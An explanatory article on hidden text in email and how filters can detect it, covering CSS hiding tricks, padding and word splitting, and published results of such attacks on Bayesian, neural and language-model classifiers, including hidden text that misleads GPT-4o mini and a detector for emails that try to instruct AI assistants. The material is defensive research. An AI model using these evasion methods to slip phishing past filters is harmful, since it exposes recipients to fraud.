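# Defending email filters against hidden text: cleaning, rendering, comparison and sender authentication

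## How an email filter reads a message

An email filter is a program that decides whether each incoming message goes to the inbox, goes to a spam folder or is not delivered. It works on the message's source, which is the addresses, headers and markup that arrive over the network. The recipient sees only what a mail program displays from that source. Hidden text, which the security industry also calls "salt", is text in the source that the recipient does not see, and visible text is text the recipient can read. An attacker can use hidden text to change the filter's decision without changing what the victim reads. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, observed more email threats that used hidden text in the second half of 2024.

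### Envelope, headers and body

In an invented example, an attacker sends a phishing email that imitates a bank. The attacker's server connects to the recipient's mail server and uses SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, to hand over an envelope and the content. *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the envelope as an originator address, to which servers send error reports, and one or more recipient addresses. The content is the message itself, which *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024) divides into a header section and a body, separated by an empty line. Each header field has a name, a colon and a value, as in "Subject: Your account".

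The From line that a mail program displays is one of those header fields. Mail servers do not need it for delivery. As KumoMTA's *SMTP envelope*, a page of documentation for a mail server program, explains, the envelope governs routing and bounces, and its sender can legitimately differ from the address in the From line. Suppose that the phishing email has the envelope sender `bounces@mailer.example` and the From line `Example Bank <help@bank.example>`. A real bank that sends its newsletter through an outside mailing company can produce the same mismatch, so the mismatch alone proves little. (Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving server check whether a domain authorised the message.)

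A filter can refuse a message outright only if it runs before the receiving server confirms that it has accepted the content. After that confirmation, the server is responsible for delivering the message or reporting that delivery failed, so a filter that runs later has to file the message somewhere.

### Several versions of one message

The body of a modern email usually has more than one part. Under the MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions) standard, each part is labelled with its content type, such as plain text, HTML or an image. A container called multipart/alternative matters particularly for hidden text. *Media Types* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996) defines its parts as different versions of the same information, which the sender orders from plainest to richest. The mail program should display the last version it can handle, or offer a choice, and should not automatically show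 several. Someone with an ordinary modern mail program therefore sees the HTML version but not the plain-text one.

Nothing in mail delivery guarantees that the two versions match. In *HTML mail*, a post to a mailing list for users of a mail-filtering tool, Skoll (2003) replied to a user who was receiving spam with a sales pitch in the HTML part and an innocuous poem, different each time, in the plain-text part. A filter that reads only the plain text classifies such a message by the poem alone, and one that reads both parts still lets the poem count in the message's favour. An old version of the test list for SpamAssassin, an open-source filter from the Apache Software Foundation, includes a rule for this discrepancy, which scores between 0.739 and 2.498 points depending on which of the filter's other components are running.

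The HTML part gives the attacker much more room. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, worked with 8,255,071 spam emails that decoy addresses had collected between 2003 and 2018. About 3.3 million of them, or 40%, contained HTML for the mail program to display. The researchers set the rest aside, because in plain text the sender has no markup with which to conceal anything. (Invisible characters are an exception, since they work in plain text as well.)

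### From HTML to text

HTML marks the structure of a document with tags, and CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) sets the colour, size and position of each element and whether it appears at all. An element often inherits its style from the elements that contain it. Betts and colleagues describe a white page on which an outer element sets all text to white and inner elements set some of it back to black. Only the black words are readable, but the markup immediately around a white word doesn't show that it is hidden.

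A simple filter ignores all of this. It deletes the tags and keeps the text between them. Here is a short invented fragment from the phishing email, in which the CSS instruction `display:none` stops an element from appearing:

```html
<p>Your acc<span style="display:none">orn</span>ount is locked.</p>
<p style="display:none">Thanks for the seed list. See you at choir on Tuesday.</p>
```

| Text a simple filter extracts | Text the recipient sees |
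|---|---|
| Your accornount is locked. | Your account is locked. |
| Thanks for the seed list. See you at choir on Tuesday. | (nothing) |

The filter's version lacks the word "account" and includes a friendly note about choir practice. The exact text depends on how the filter strips the tags. Betts and colleagues built an extractor of this type to stand in for a theoretical mail filter, and treated tags as separators between words. Their method would turn the first line into "Your acc orn ount is locked", which still lacks the word "account".

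Web browsers can give programmers the text in either column of the table. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, contrasts two properties of a page element: `textContent` returns the text of every element inside it, while `innerText` takes CSS into account and leaves out hidden elements. To return `innerText`, the browser has to bring its layout calculations up to date, which MDN warns can take a lot of computation. This is one reason a filter with millions of messages to process might only strip tags.

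Real filters add steps before and after extracting the text. According to its documentation on rule types, SpamAssassin first decodes the message, because mail software often encodes text for transport. It then converts the HTML to text and replaces each run of spaces and line breaks with a single space. It puts the subject line in front of the body and tests its body rules on one paragraph at a time. Its "rawbody" rules instead test the decoded source with the HTML intact, so an administrator can write rules about the markup itself.

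Unlike the simple filter above, SpamAssassin's word-statistics component collects visible and hidden text separately, according to the source code of a release candidate for version 4.0.0. It puts a prefix on every hidden word, so that a hidden "choir" and a visible "choir" have separate histories. Rspamd's *[Rework] Save invisible content to a separate buffer*, a change to the code of another open-source filter, also keeps visible and hidden text apart. Both programs still depend on recognising which text is hidden, which is difficult.

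### From text to tokens to a score

The filter next splits the text into tokens, the units it counts or looks up. In a word-statistics filter, a token is roughly a word. SpamAssassin trims punctuation from the ends of words, drops tokens shorter than three characters and skips very common words such as "your". It cuts tokens longer than 15 characters to their first seven and marks them as shortened. It also makes tokens from link addresses and header fields. Under the word rules, the visible sentence in the table leaves "account" and "locked", while the tag-stripped version leaves "accornount" and "locked".

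Each token then receives a probability based on the messages the filter has learned from. If a token occurred in $s$ of $S$ spam messages and in $h$ of $H$ legitimate ones, its spam probability is

$$p = \frac{s/S}{s/S + h/H}$$

Suppose "locked" occurred in 30 of 1,000 spam messages and in 5 of 5,000 legitimate ones. The rates are 3% and 0.1%, so $p$ is about 0.97. This formula would give an extreme value to a token that has appeared only once or twice, so SpamAssassin moves the result for rare tokens towards a default. A token that has never appeared before, as is presumably the case for "accornount", has no probability and is ignored. The filter then combines the probabilities farthest from 0.5, from up to 150 tokens, into one number for the whole message.

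In SpamAssassin, that number triggers one of a set of rules, each of which carries points. The filter adds that rule's points to those from every other rule that matched, and the sum is the message's score. Points can be negative when a rule matches a sign of legitimate mail.

### Thresholds and false positives

The filter compares the score with a threshold to decide whether a message is spam. By default, SpamAssassin treats a message as spam if it scores 5.0 or more. The manual calls that setting "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to choose something like 8.0 or 10.0. In SpamAssassin's *RFE*, a 2003 request for enhancement, an administrator posted the log entry for a spam message that scored 8.2 on a server with a threshold of 6. The server caught the message, but it would have reached the inbox if the threshold had been 10.0.

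Providers accept such misses to limit false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter treats as malicious. A missed spam message usually wastes only a moment of the recipient's time, though a missed phishing email can do far more harm. A job offer or an invoice in the spam folder may go unread for weeks, because the recipient has no reason to look for it. The SpamAssassin manual advises against automatic deletion because users will complain, and suggests a threshold of at least 15.0 for anyone who insists on it. The IETF draft allows a site's server to refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site, but warns that if sites do this too freely, people will no longer be able to rely on email.

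A test from about 2004 measured the trade-off between catching spam and losing legitimate email. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 2129*, a developer ran the word-statistics classifier on 39,987 legitimate messages and 23,337 spam messages. The classifier scored each message from 0 to 1, treating scores below 0.30 as legitimate, scores above 0.70 as spam and those in between as unsure. It marked 2 legitimate messages as spam and 243 spam messages as legitimate. It was unsure about 3,617 spam messages, more than 15% of the total, and about 304 legitimate ones. Treating everything above 0.30 as spam would have caught those 3,617 but raised the number of false positives from 2 to 306. The developer's reported cost of $655.10 matches a charge of $10 for each false positive, $1 for each missed spam message and 10 cents for each unsure message.

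Mail from 2004 is a poor guide to the error rates of current filters, but the trade-off is the same today. This trade-off also makes hidden text worthwhile for attackers. Because providers set the threshold high to protect legitimate mail, an attacker can get a phishing email's score below it without having to make the email look perfectly innocent.

### Four kinds of classifier

The part of the filter that produces the score is the classifier, and most filters combine several.

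A hand-written rule is a pattern with a point value. One sample rule in SpamAssassin's manual matches messages that claim to comply with a particular US Senate bill, and another matches sender addresses that mix digits and letters in a certain way. Administrators can read and correct such rules, but a rule about wording matches only the wording its author foresaw.

Word-statistics models, often called Bayesian filters, use token probabilities like those above. They learn from messages that people or other rules have sorted, so they adapt as spam changes. Most of them ignore word order.

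Neural networks also learn from sorted examples, but they convert the text into long lists of numbers and adjust millions of weights until the output matches the correct labels. They can use context, so "locked" counts differently beside "account" than beside "bicycle". Some commercial filters use them alongside older methods. Cisco Talos, for example, describes Cisco's product as a combination of deep learning, other machine learning and language processing.

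Large language models are neural networks that developers first train to predict text in general. An operator can give such a model an email and an instruction to judge it, and get back a verdict with reasons, often without training the model on sorted mail. The model's tokens are usually fragments of words, so inserting a character into a word changes the tokens here too. The model receives the email and the instruction as one stream of text, which gives an attacker another reason to hide words in the email.

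### Padding and word splitting

The invented fragment contains both main uses of hidden text. One is padding, which adds harmless words, sentences or whole documents to outweigh the signs of a malicious message, as the note about choir practice does. The 2003 enhancement request began with a real case, a spam message containing many ordinary words in white on a white background. The word-statistics classifier gave it a neutral 0.5, although it also contained many tokens seen in earlier spam. A separate rule detected the invisible font but added too few points, and the message passed as legitimate.

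Word splitting means putting hidden characters or tags inside a word so that software no longer recognises it. Hidden letters can make software read "account" as "accornount", for example. Attackers often split the words a filter is most likely to look for. Cisco Talos found phishing emails with hidden characters between the letters of "Wells Fargo" and "Norton LifeLock", which kept software from extracting the brand names.

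Betts and colleagues examined 984 spam emails by hand and found hidden content in 370. Of these, 214 contained added paragraphs and 186 contained disrupted words, with some overlap. Another 23 had whole hidden words inserted into sentences to break up suspicious phrases, a method not found in the sample after 2011. The researchers chose the sample to cover many years, message lengths and degrees of difference between source and display, so 370 in 984 is not an estimate of how common hidden text is in spam generally.

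A filter can defend against hidden text in four ways, which act at different points on the message's path. It can remove the hidden text before classification, so the classifier receives only what the recipient could read. It can render the message, turning the HTML and CSS into the picture a mail program displays, and classify what appears in it. It can compare the visible text with the hidden text and treat a suspicious difference as evidence in itself. Or it can give more weight to who sent the message, which hidden text in the body can't change.

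## What counts as hidden text

Hidden text is text in an email's source that the recipient does not see. A filter's developers need a more precise definition before the filter can remove hidden text or compare it with visible text.

"Text" means words and characters that software could take for the content of the message. Tag names, CSS instructions, link addresses and routing headers don't count, because no sender expects a recipient to read them. The recipient "sees" whatever is readable after opening the message and scrolling through it normally. Words found only by inspecting the source, or by dragging the mouse across a blank area to reveal white text, don't count as seen. Mail programs differ in the CSS they support, so the same words can be hidden in one program and visible in another. Whether text counts as hidden doesn't depend on the sender's purpose.

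Several other ways of confusing a filter don't count as hidden text, and removing hidden text doesn't stop them. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected 386 phishing emails that users had reported to a French anti-spam organisation in 2024. In 181 of them (47%), the main message was a picture of text. This is the reverse of hidden text, since the recipient can read words that the source does not contain as text. Another 120 emails (31%) used Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Mail programs decode Base64 before displaying a message, so the recipient reads it normally. Cisco Talos found a scam email imitating the retailer Costco that contained many unnecessary HTML tags, which displayed nothing but weren't text.

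### Ways to hide text

Betts and colleagues counted an email as containing hidden content if its source included text that was missing from the rendered view but would have appeared without the HTML and CSS. This test works well for text hidden by styling, which is most of what people mean by the term.

The simplest way to hide text is to style it so that the mail program does not draw it. `display:none` also removes the space the text would have taken up, while `visibility:hidden` leaves that space blank.

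Text can also be too small to read. Betts and colleagues often found font sizes of 3 pixels or less. Size can be hard to check because CSS lets a sender set it relative to the surrounding text. In the discussion of *Bug 3139* (Wilton, 2004), a request that SpamAssassin ignore invisible text, one user complained that the filter's rule for tiny fonts matched his legitimate notification emails, which used a font size of "1.2em", or 1.2 times the size of the surrounding text. That is normally larger than average, but the user pointed out that it could be invisible if the surrounding text were small enough.

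Text can be too faint to read if it is transparent or close in colour to its background. That background may be set in a different part of the markup. Betts and colleagues give the example of red text that CSS positions on top of a separate red element, so that a person sees only a red block even though the software draws every letter.

Other styling moves text out of view or cuts it off. One phishing email that Cisco Talos examined shifted meaningless characters almost 10,000 pixels to the side, far off the screen. In an HTML attachment, Talos also found German phrases that were transparent, had no width or height and were clipped to shapes with no area. Attackers probably combine methods so that the text stays hidden if a program ignores one of them, but each added method also gives a filter another chance to detect the text.

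Three further kinds of hidden text fail the test that Betts and colleagues used, though they meet the definition:

- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, normally display as nothing whether or not the message has any styling. Software still reads them as characters.
- **HTML comments** are notes in the markup that browsers skip. A filter that extracts text properly skips them too, but a scanner that searches the raw source does not. Microsoft Outlook can display the contents of specially marked comments, so even a comment is not always hidden. Betts and colleagues set aside 134,686 emails with markup of this type because each could have more than one displayed version.
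- **A plain-text alternative** is hidden from anyone whose mail program displays the HTML version instead.

An email's plain-text alternative can count as hidden text, but it is easy to overlook because no markup conceals it. Dalmiere and colleagues found 81 phishing emails (21%) whose plain-text part differed from the HTML part and was often innocuous or unrelated. Another method, hiding meaningful text with styling or markup, appeared in 59 emails (15%), and 58 (15%) contained long hidden strings of random characters. The sample size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The sample is also selective, because users had noticed and reported every email in it. Even so, a definition that covered only CSS would have missed a common method.

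Recipients occasionally see words from the plain-text version. Gmail's search results may show an extract from it, according to *Set custom preheader/preview text*, a help page from the mailing platform Customer.io.

### Talos's classification

In 2025 Cisco Talos published a classification of hidden text based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. It sorts examples by where the text is, what it consists of and which CSS properties hide it.

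| Aspect | Categories | An example from Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Preheader, header, attachment, body | A line about soup recipes in the preheader of an email imitating a health insurer |
| Content | Characters, paragraphs, comments | Irrelevant comments between the pieces of an encoded link in an HTML attachment |
| CSS property | Text, visibility and display, clipping and sizing | A friendly order confirmation in 1-pixel type in an email imitating PayPal |

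Talos found hidden text most often in the body of the email and least often in the header and the preheader (the short text that follows the subject line in the inbox list). Three groups of style properties can hide text. Text properties include font size and colour. Visibility and display properties include opacity and two instructions that stop text from appearing. Clipping and sizing properties shrink the box that contains the text or cut off whatever does not fit.

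The classification helps filter writers because each aspect suggests a different check. For example, a filter that examines only the body will miss text hidden in an attachment, and one that looks for long hidden paragraphs will miss single characters inside a brand name. But the last row of the table doesn't apply to comments and invisible characters, which need no CSS, and the plain-text alternative has no category of its own.

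### Almost the same colour

Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime Security, described a 2026 phishing email that contained text coloured #E1F0F5 on a background of #E6F3F7. Both colours are very pale blues. On a scale from 0 to 255, their red, green and blue values are (225, 240, 245) for the text and (230, 243, 247) for the background.

W3C's *Technique G18*, guidance from the main standards body for the web, contains a formula for the contrast between two colours. It first converts each colour value $v$ into an amount of light. For all but the darkest values, the conversion is

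$$\left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

The converted values $R$, $G$ and $B$ then give the colour's relative luminance, a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Green has the largest weight because it contributes most to perceived brightness:

$$L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

The text has a luminance of about 0.849 and the background about 0.876. The contrast ratio adds 0.05 to each and divides the lighter by the darker:

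$$\frac{0.876 + 0.05}{0.849 + 0.05} \approx 1.03$$

The contrast ratio between text and its background ranges from 1 to 1 for identical colours to 21 to 1 for black on white. The minimum in the accessibility guidelines is 4.5 to 1 for text of normal size, so text with a ratio close to 1 to 1 is practically invisible.

A rule that looks for identical colours would still miss this text, because the codes E1F0F5 and E6F3F7 are different. This weakness has been public for more than two decades. Virus Bulletin's *Camouflage* (2003), an entry in a catalogue of spammers' methods, describes the use of very similar colours instead of identical ones. An early SpamAssassin rule file had separate rules for text in the same colour as its background and text in a similar colour.

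A better rule sets a minimum contrast, but there is no obvious value to choose. W3C's guideline of 4.5 to 1 would be far too strict for a filter, because a pale grey footer at 4 to 1 falls short of it even though most recipients can read the text. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, the guideline is meant to let people with moderately low vision read without special equipment. W3C's *Contrast (Enhanced)* explains that people with 20/40 vision need about 1.5 times the 3 to 1 minimum that an older standard set for people with normal vision.

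SpamAssassin uses a much lower limit. Debian's *Color.pm*, a copy of part of the filter's source code from the Linux distribution Debian, calculates a distance between two colours from the differences in red, green and blue, with the same weights as the luminance formula. For the phishing email, the differences are 5, 3 and 2:

$$\sqrt{(0.2126 \times 5)^2 + (0.7152 \times 3)^2 + (0.0722 \times 2)^2} \approx 2.4$$

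The largest possible distance is about 191. Debian's *HTML.pm*, the file that decides which text is invisible, treats anything under 12 as hidden, so the filter would recognise this text. According to a comment in the code, text below that limit is very difficult to read, and a limit of 14 to 16 might also work, after testing. For grey text on white, a distance of 12 corresponds to a contrast of about 1.15 to 1, so text a little above the limit counts as visible even though many recipients would overlook it.

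The same file treats text as hidden if its font is smaller than 8 pixels or if it has `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`. The text in the phishing email is exactly 8 pixels, so it passes the size check and only the colour check identifies it. The file has no check for zero opacity, clipping or zero-size boxes.

Colour checks can also flag visible text as hidden. Buttondown's *HTML_FONT_LOW_CONTRAST*, a help page from a newsletter service, explains that SpamAssassin sometimes fails to detect the background behind text, so it treats white text in a black box as white text on a white page. Buttondown advises senders to repeat the background colour on the text itself.

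In a 2005 comment on his own request, Wilton argued that what counts as invisible depends partly on human physiology. A spammer can try different sizes and colours and look at the results, but a filter has to calculate what a person would see. Any numerical limit is an approximation, and developers have to choose it by testing on real mail.

### Hidden content in legitimate mail

Legitimate senders hide content too, often with the same CSS as attackers. Newsletters most often do this to control their preview text. Mail programs normally take the preview in the inbox list from the first words of the message, which may be as useless as a link to view the email in a browser. To get a better preview, a sender can put a sentence at the top of the message and hide it with CSS, so that the recipient sees it in the inbox list but not in the opened message. This sentence is hidden text under the definition,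 but a filter that removes it discards words that may have persuaded the recipient to open the email. Attackers can also use hidden preview text to persuade recipients.

If an email's preview sentence is short, the mail program fills the remaining space with the next words it finds. *The Preview Text Hack You May Want to Use in Every Email*, an article by the email-marketing company Litmus, recommends preventing this with a hidden run of zero-width non-joiners, soft hyphens and special spaces. Customer.io adds hidden spacing characters automatically, and users of its older editors cannot turn this off. These characters are hidden text by any definition. Cisco Talos also found zero-width non-joiners between the letters of "Norton LifeLock" in a phishing email. Newsletters put the characters together after the preview, whereas the phishing email put them inside a name. Litmus reports that years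 of using the method in its own campaigns have never harmed delivery. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that major filters tolerate such characters after the preview.

Duplicate layouts are another common case. A design that suits a wide screen may not suit a phone, so a sender can include two versions of an element and let CSS show the one that fits the screen. WSB Wiki, a documentation site for staff of the Wisconsin School of Business, describes an email editor with separate switches to hide any element on desktops or on phones. If the element contains words, the version not shown is hidden text. It usually repeats what the recipient can already read, so it adds little that could mislead a filter. It may also become visible by accident. In *Outlook email shows both mobile image and desktop image* (2026), a forum post, an email designer reported that desktop Outlook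 displayed both versions, one above the other.

A tracking pixel is a tiny or transparent image that a mail program downloads when the recipient opens the message. The sender can see from the download that someone has opened it, and may also learn the recipient's IP address and mail program, as Cisco Talos describes. A tracking pixel contains no words, so it is hidden content but not hidden text. A filter that counts every invisible element would count tracking pixels along with hidden text.

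Text for screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud to blind people, counts as hidden text because the definition concerns what a recipient sees, but it has a legitimate purpose. *CSS in Action*, a guide from the web-accessibility organisation WebAIM, recommends moving such text far off the screen or clipping it to a single pixel, because screen readers still read it. They ignore text with `display:none`, which is hidden from everyone. Talos found very similar styling in phishing emails, and a blind recipient of the email with the shifted characters may well have heard the gibberish. WebAIM advises using text for screen readers rarely and for information that is obvious to sighted readers, such as the label of a search box. Long off-screen paragraphs unrelated to the message are therefore much more suspicious than a few words of explanation.

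Filler counts as visible text if a recipient can read it by scrolling down. Suppose the phishing email from the invented bank has a short warning and a button, then several screens of blank space, and then a page of ordinary black text about gardening. Few recipients would scroll that far, but anyone who did could read it. The gardening text can serve as padding just as well as a hidden paragraph, yet even a perfect tool for removing hidden text would leave it in place. The phishing email with the pale blue text also had an empty area at the bottom, but scrolling down to it would not have revealed any words.

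### Hidden content in spam and legitimate mail

Legitimate mail hides content for many reasons, but hidden content can still be a sign of spam. Cisco Talos searched mail from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for a few simple CSS settings, including zero font size, zero opacity, zero width or height and `display:none`. It found them much more often in spam, a category that included phishing and other threats, than in legitimate messages.

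The result is evidence that filters should check for hidden content, but it does not show how common hidden text is. The search also counted tracking pixels and duplicate layouts, which Talos acknowledges are normal in legitimate mail. It would have missed the pale blue text in the 2026 phishing email, because that text's size and opacity were not zero. If pixels and layouts account for most of the legitimate matches, the difference for hidden text alone is larger than Talos reported.

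The choice of messages is a more serious problem. Talos used mail that customers of Cisco's product had reclassified because they disagreed with the filter's verdict. The spam in such a sample has often got past the filter, perhaps because of its hidden text, and the legitimate messages have often been blocked by mistake, perhaps because they contained hidden content. Both groups may therefore contain more hidden content than ordinary mail, and the size of the difference between them may be different in other mail.

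A filter can reasonably add some points for hidden content, but treating all of it as malicious would produce many false positives. Software can check how a message displays to detect hidden content, but inferring that the sender meant to deceive takes more evidence. A hidden second layout for phones reveals almost nothing about intent, whereas random hidden letters in the middle of a bank's name are hard to explain innocently.

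## How hidden text changes a filter's verdict

A word-statistics filter treats every word it reads as evidence, so hidden words can count as much as visible ones. Naive Bayes, the simplest filter of this type, makes the effect easy to calculate. It treats each word as independent evidence, as if the presence of "account" had no bearing on the presence of "locked". Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write its score as a sum:

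$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam. Each later term compares how often one feature $X_i$, usually a word, occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Words more common in spam raise the sum, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. The sum is the log-odds that the message is spam, which the filter compares with its threshold.

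### A worked example

Suppose a filter receives equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, so the first term is 0, and its threshold is also 0. The visible words of the invented bank's phishing email contribute +6 in total. With natural logarithms, that means odds of about 400 to 1 that the message is spam. The attacker then hides 200 different harmless words in the message, each of which contributes −0.05:

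$$6 + 200 \times (-0.05) = -4$$

The odds are now about 55 to 1 that the message is legitimate, although the recipient sees exactly the same email.

Many ordinary words would work as hidden text, because a word contributes −0.05 if it is only about 5% more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The first 120 hidden words bring the sum down to the threshold. If the provider had set the threshold at +2 to protect legitimate mail, 80 would be enough.

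Word splitting removes evidence of spam instead of outweighing it. In the earlier example, "locked" occurred in 3% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so it adds log 30, or about 3.4, to the total. If hidden letters turn "locked" into a string the filter has never encountered, the visible total falls from 6 to 2.6, and the attacker needs only 52 of the hidden words to reach the threshold. Splitting alone can at best reduce the suspicious words' contribution to zero, whereas padding can lower the total as far as the attacker likes.

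Real filters differ from this formula in ways that matter to an attacker. SpamBayes, an open-source word-statistics filter, mostly ignores words with a spam probability between 0.4 and 0.6, according to Montanaro's post to its developers' mailing list, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004). A contribution of −0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 0.49, so a filter with this rule would ignore all 200 words. But a word with a probability of 0.4 contributes −0.41, so 25 such words would lower the score as much as the 200 do in the formula. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the filter POPFile counts every occurrence of a word, so an attacker can repeat one effective word instead of finding many.

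### The attacks of 2004 and 2005

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested padding on a very short spam message advertising spyware removal. They made 1,000 versions for each amount of padding and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classified 943 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 200, it classified all of them as legitimate. Random dictionary words worked less well, and even 400 of them got only 858 versions through.

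CRM114 caught every version. Wittel and Wu suggested that it recognised suspicious sequences of words in the padding. Montanaro was surprised that SpamBayes did so badly, since common words should have fallen in the range it ignores. The experiment used a single spam message, so its percentages are weak evidence about spam in general, but it showed that padding that defeats one filter can fail completely against another.

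Lowd and Meek worked on a larger scale, training two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but adjusts them together to separate spam from legitimate mail. From the filters' weights, they estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
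|---|---|---|
| Words common in public text and rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search using test messages | 59 (about 3,100 tests) | 20 (about 4,300 tests) |
| Thorough search using test messages | 29 (about 62,000 tests) | 9 (about 69,000 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but much easier to defeat after a search for effective words, because it gave some words very large weights. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers already used them.

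An attacker searching for good words has to find out which test messages get through. The attacker can learn this from an account on the target system or from a tracking pixel. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment that sent 10,000 spam messages to one user and used tracking pixels to identify a small set of effective words. Blocking remote images defeats the tracking-pixel method.

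The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Their attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After they added padded spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. However, the simulated attacker kept drawing words from the same list of 1,000, and retraining is likely to help less if every message contains different padding.

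### Neural networks

A neural network calculates its verdict from all the text it receives, though it does not add up a fixed weight for each word. It may have learned, correctly, that paragraphs about meetings and projects usually belong to legitimate mail. After simple text extraction, nothing in the network's input distinguishes a hidden paragraph from a visible one.

The position of the padding can matter too, because many models have a maximum input length. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, to recognise spam from the first 32 tokens of a message. A hidden paragraph at the top could use up those tokens and keep the phishing text out of the model's input. Tang and Li inserted harmless words and sentences at several positions and found both models vulnerable.

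The most informative recent test of padding comes from Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhishSigma++*. They collected 29,142 emails, half of them malicious, and padded the malicious ones with text from legitimate emails until it made up a chosen share of the body. The table gives each classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier catches most malicious mail and rarely flags legitimate mail.

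| Classifier | No padding | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Naive Bayes, retrained | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DistilBERT | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PhishSigma++, retrained | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Based on its F1 score, SpamBayes caught only about 1% of the malicious mail at 80% padding. Assuming that its false positives stayed the same, since the legitimate emails had no padding, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) went from catching 94% of the malicious mail to about 61%. Most of that drop occurred by 40% padding.

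The results for PhishSigma++, the researchers' own system, barely changed. It relies mainly on relationships between the sender, the links and certain types of keyword, such as a link whose domain doesn't match the sender's. The comparison favours it, though, because the researchers retrained it on padded mail and did not retrain SpamBayes, BERT or DistilBERT. They also retrained the naive Bayes classifier, but its F1 still fell to 0.50. Retraining worked much less well here than it did for Lowd and Meek, perhaps because the padding came from many real emails instead of a single word list.

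Less padding has a smaller effect. In the research poster *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt (2026) of Washington State University trained DistilBERT and a word-statistics model on about 82,000 emails. Their attack results evidently come from DistilBERT, since the starting detection rate of 99.7% matches its accuracy, while the word-statistics model's accuracy was 98.6%.

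| Change to the phishing email | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Harmless words at the end | 99.0% |
| Harmless words at the beginning | 95.9% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 88.0% |

The words included "meeting", "report" and "thanks". Placing them at the beginning raised the share of phishing emails the model missed from 0.3% to 4.1%. Liu and Stirewalt suggest that the model is especially sensitive to the start of a message. Rewriting worked better than either kind of padding, and it needs no hidden text, so a filter that removed all hidden text would still be vulnerable to it.

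The choice of padding can matter more than the amount. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, tested a detector for emails that try to give orders to AI assistants. Padding the attacks with random legitimate emails did not lower the share it caught, but padding them with words selected for their strongly negative weights did, including everyday words such as "please", "design" and "minutes". The result may not apply to neural phishing filters, because this detector adds up weights, like the filters of 2005, and detects a different kind of attack.

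### Word splitting and neural networks

Word splitting can also mislead neural networks. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) inserted random letters into the words most typical of spam. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 64.4% for an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and from 98.9% to 77.1% for one that looks for short patterns of words. Almost all the new errors were spam messages that the networks accepted as legitimate. The researchers had used the first network to choose the words, which helps explain why its accuracy fell most. The inserted letters were visible, but simple text extraction would produce the same text if they were hidden.

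*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) reported a similar fall, but most of the errors were false positives. On 275 emails from a collection with altered words and letters, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 63.6%, and that of a word-statistics model fell from 98.6% to 64.0%. DistilBERT still caught 91% of the phishing emails but flagged 76% of the legitimate ones, so its low accuracy is not evidence that attackers could easily evade it.

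Tests on text messages suggest that invisible characters can be especially damaging. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that fastText, a simple and fast text classifier, was only about 33% accurate under attacks that a reader would not notice. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), GPT-4 resisted altered spam well, but a DeepSeek model did worse on altered messages than on the originals in several tests, particularly those with invisible or reordered characters. Text messages are short, so each damaged word probably matters more than it would in an email.

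### Misreading the purpose or language of a message

Cisco Talos showed how hidden text might affect a large language model. Its researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, the whole HTML source of a phishing email about an expiring Outlook password. The model classified the email's intent as "neutral". After the researchers added a short piece of hidden text, it answered "positive". In a second demonstration, hidden text changed the answer from "Request Action", which was correct, to "Schedule Meeting".

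Cisco Talos presented these as simple examples of what an attacker could do, not as attacks that had succeeded. The model was only labelling the message, and a complete filter would also consider the links and the sender. Much stronger models are now available, and a model that receives the HTML can in principle detect that some text has a font size of zero. Still, the examples show that a language model does not automatically ignore text that a person can't see.

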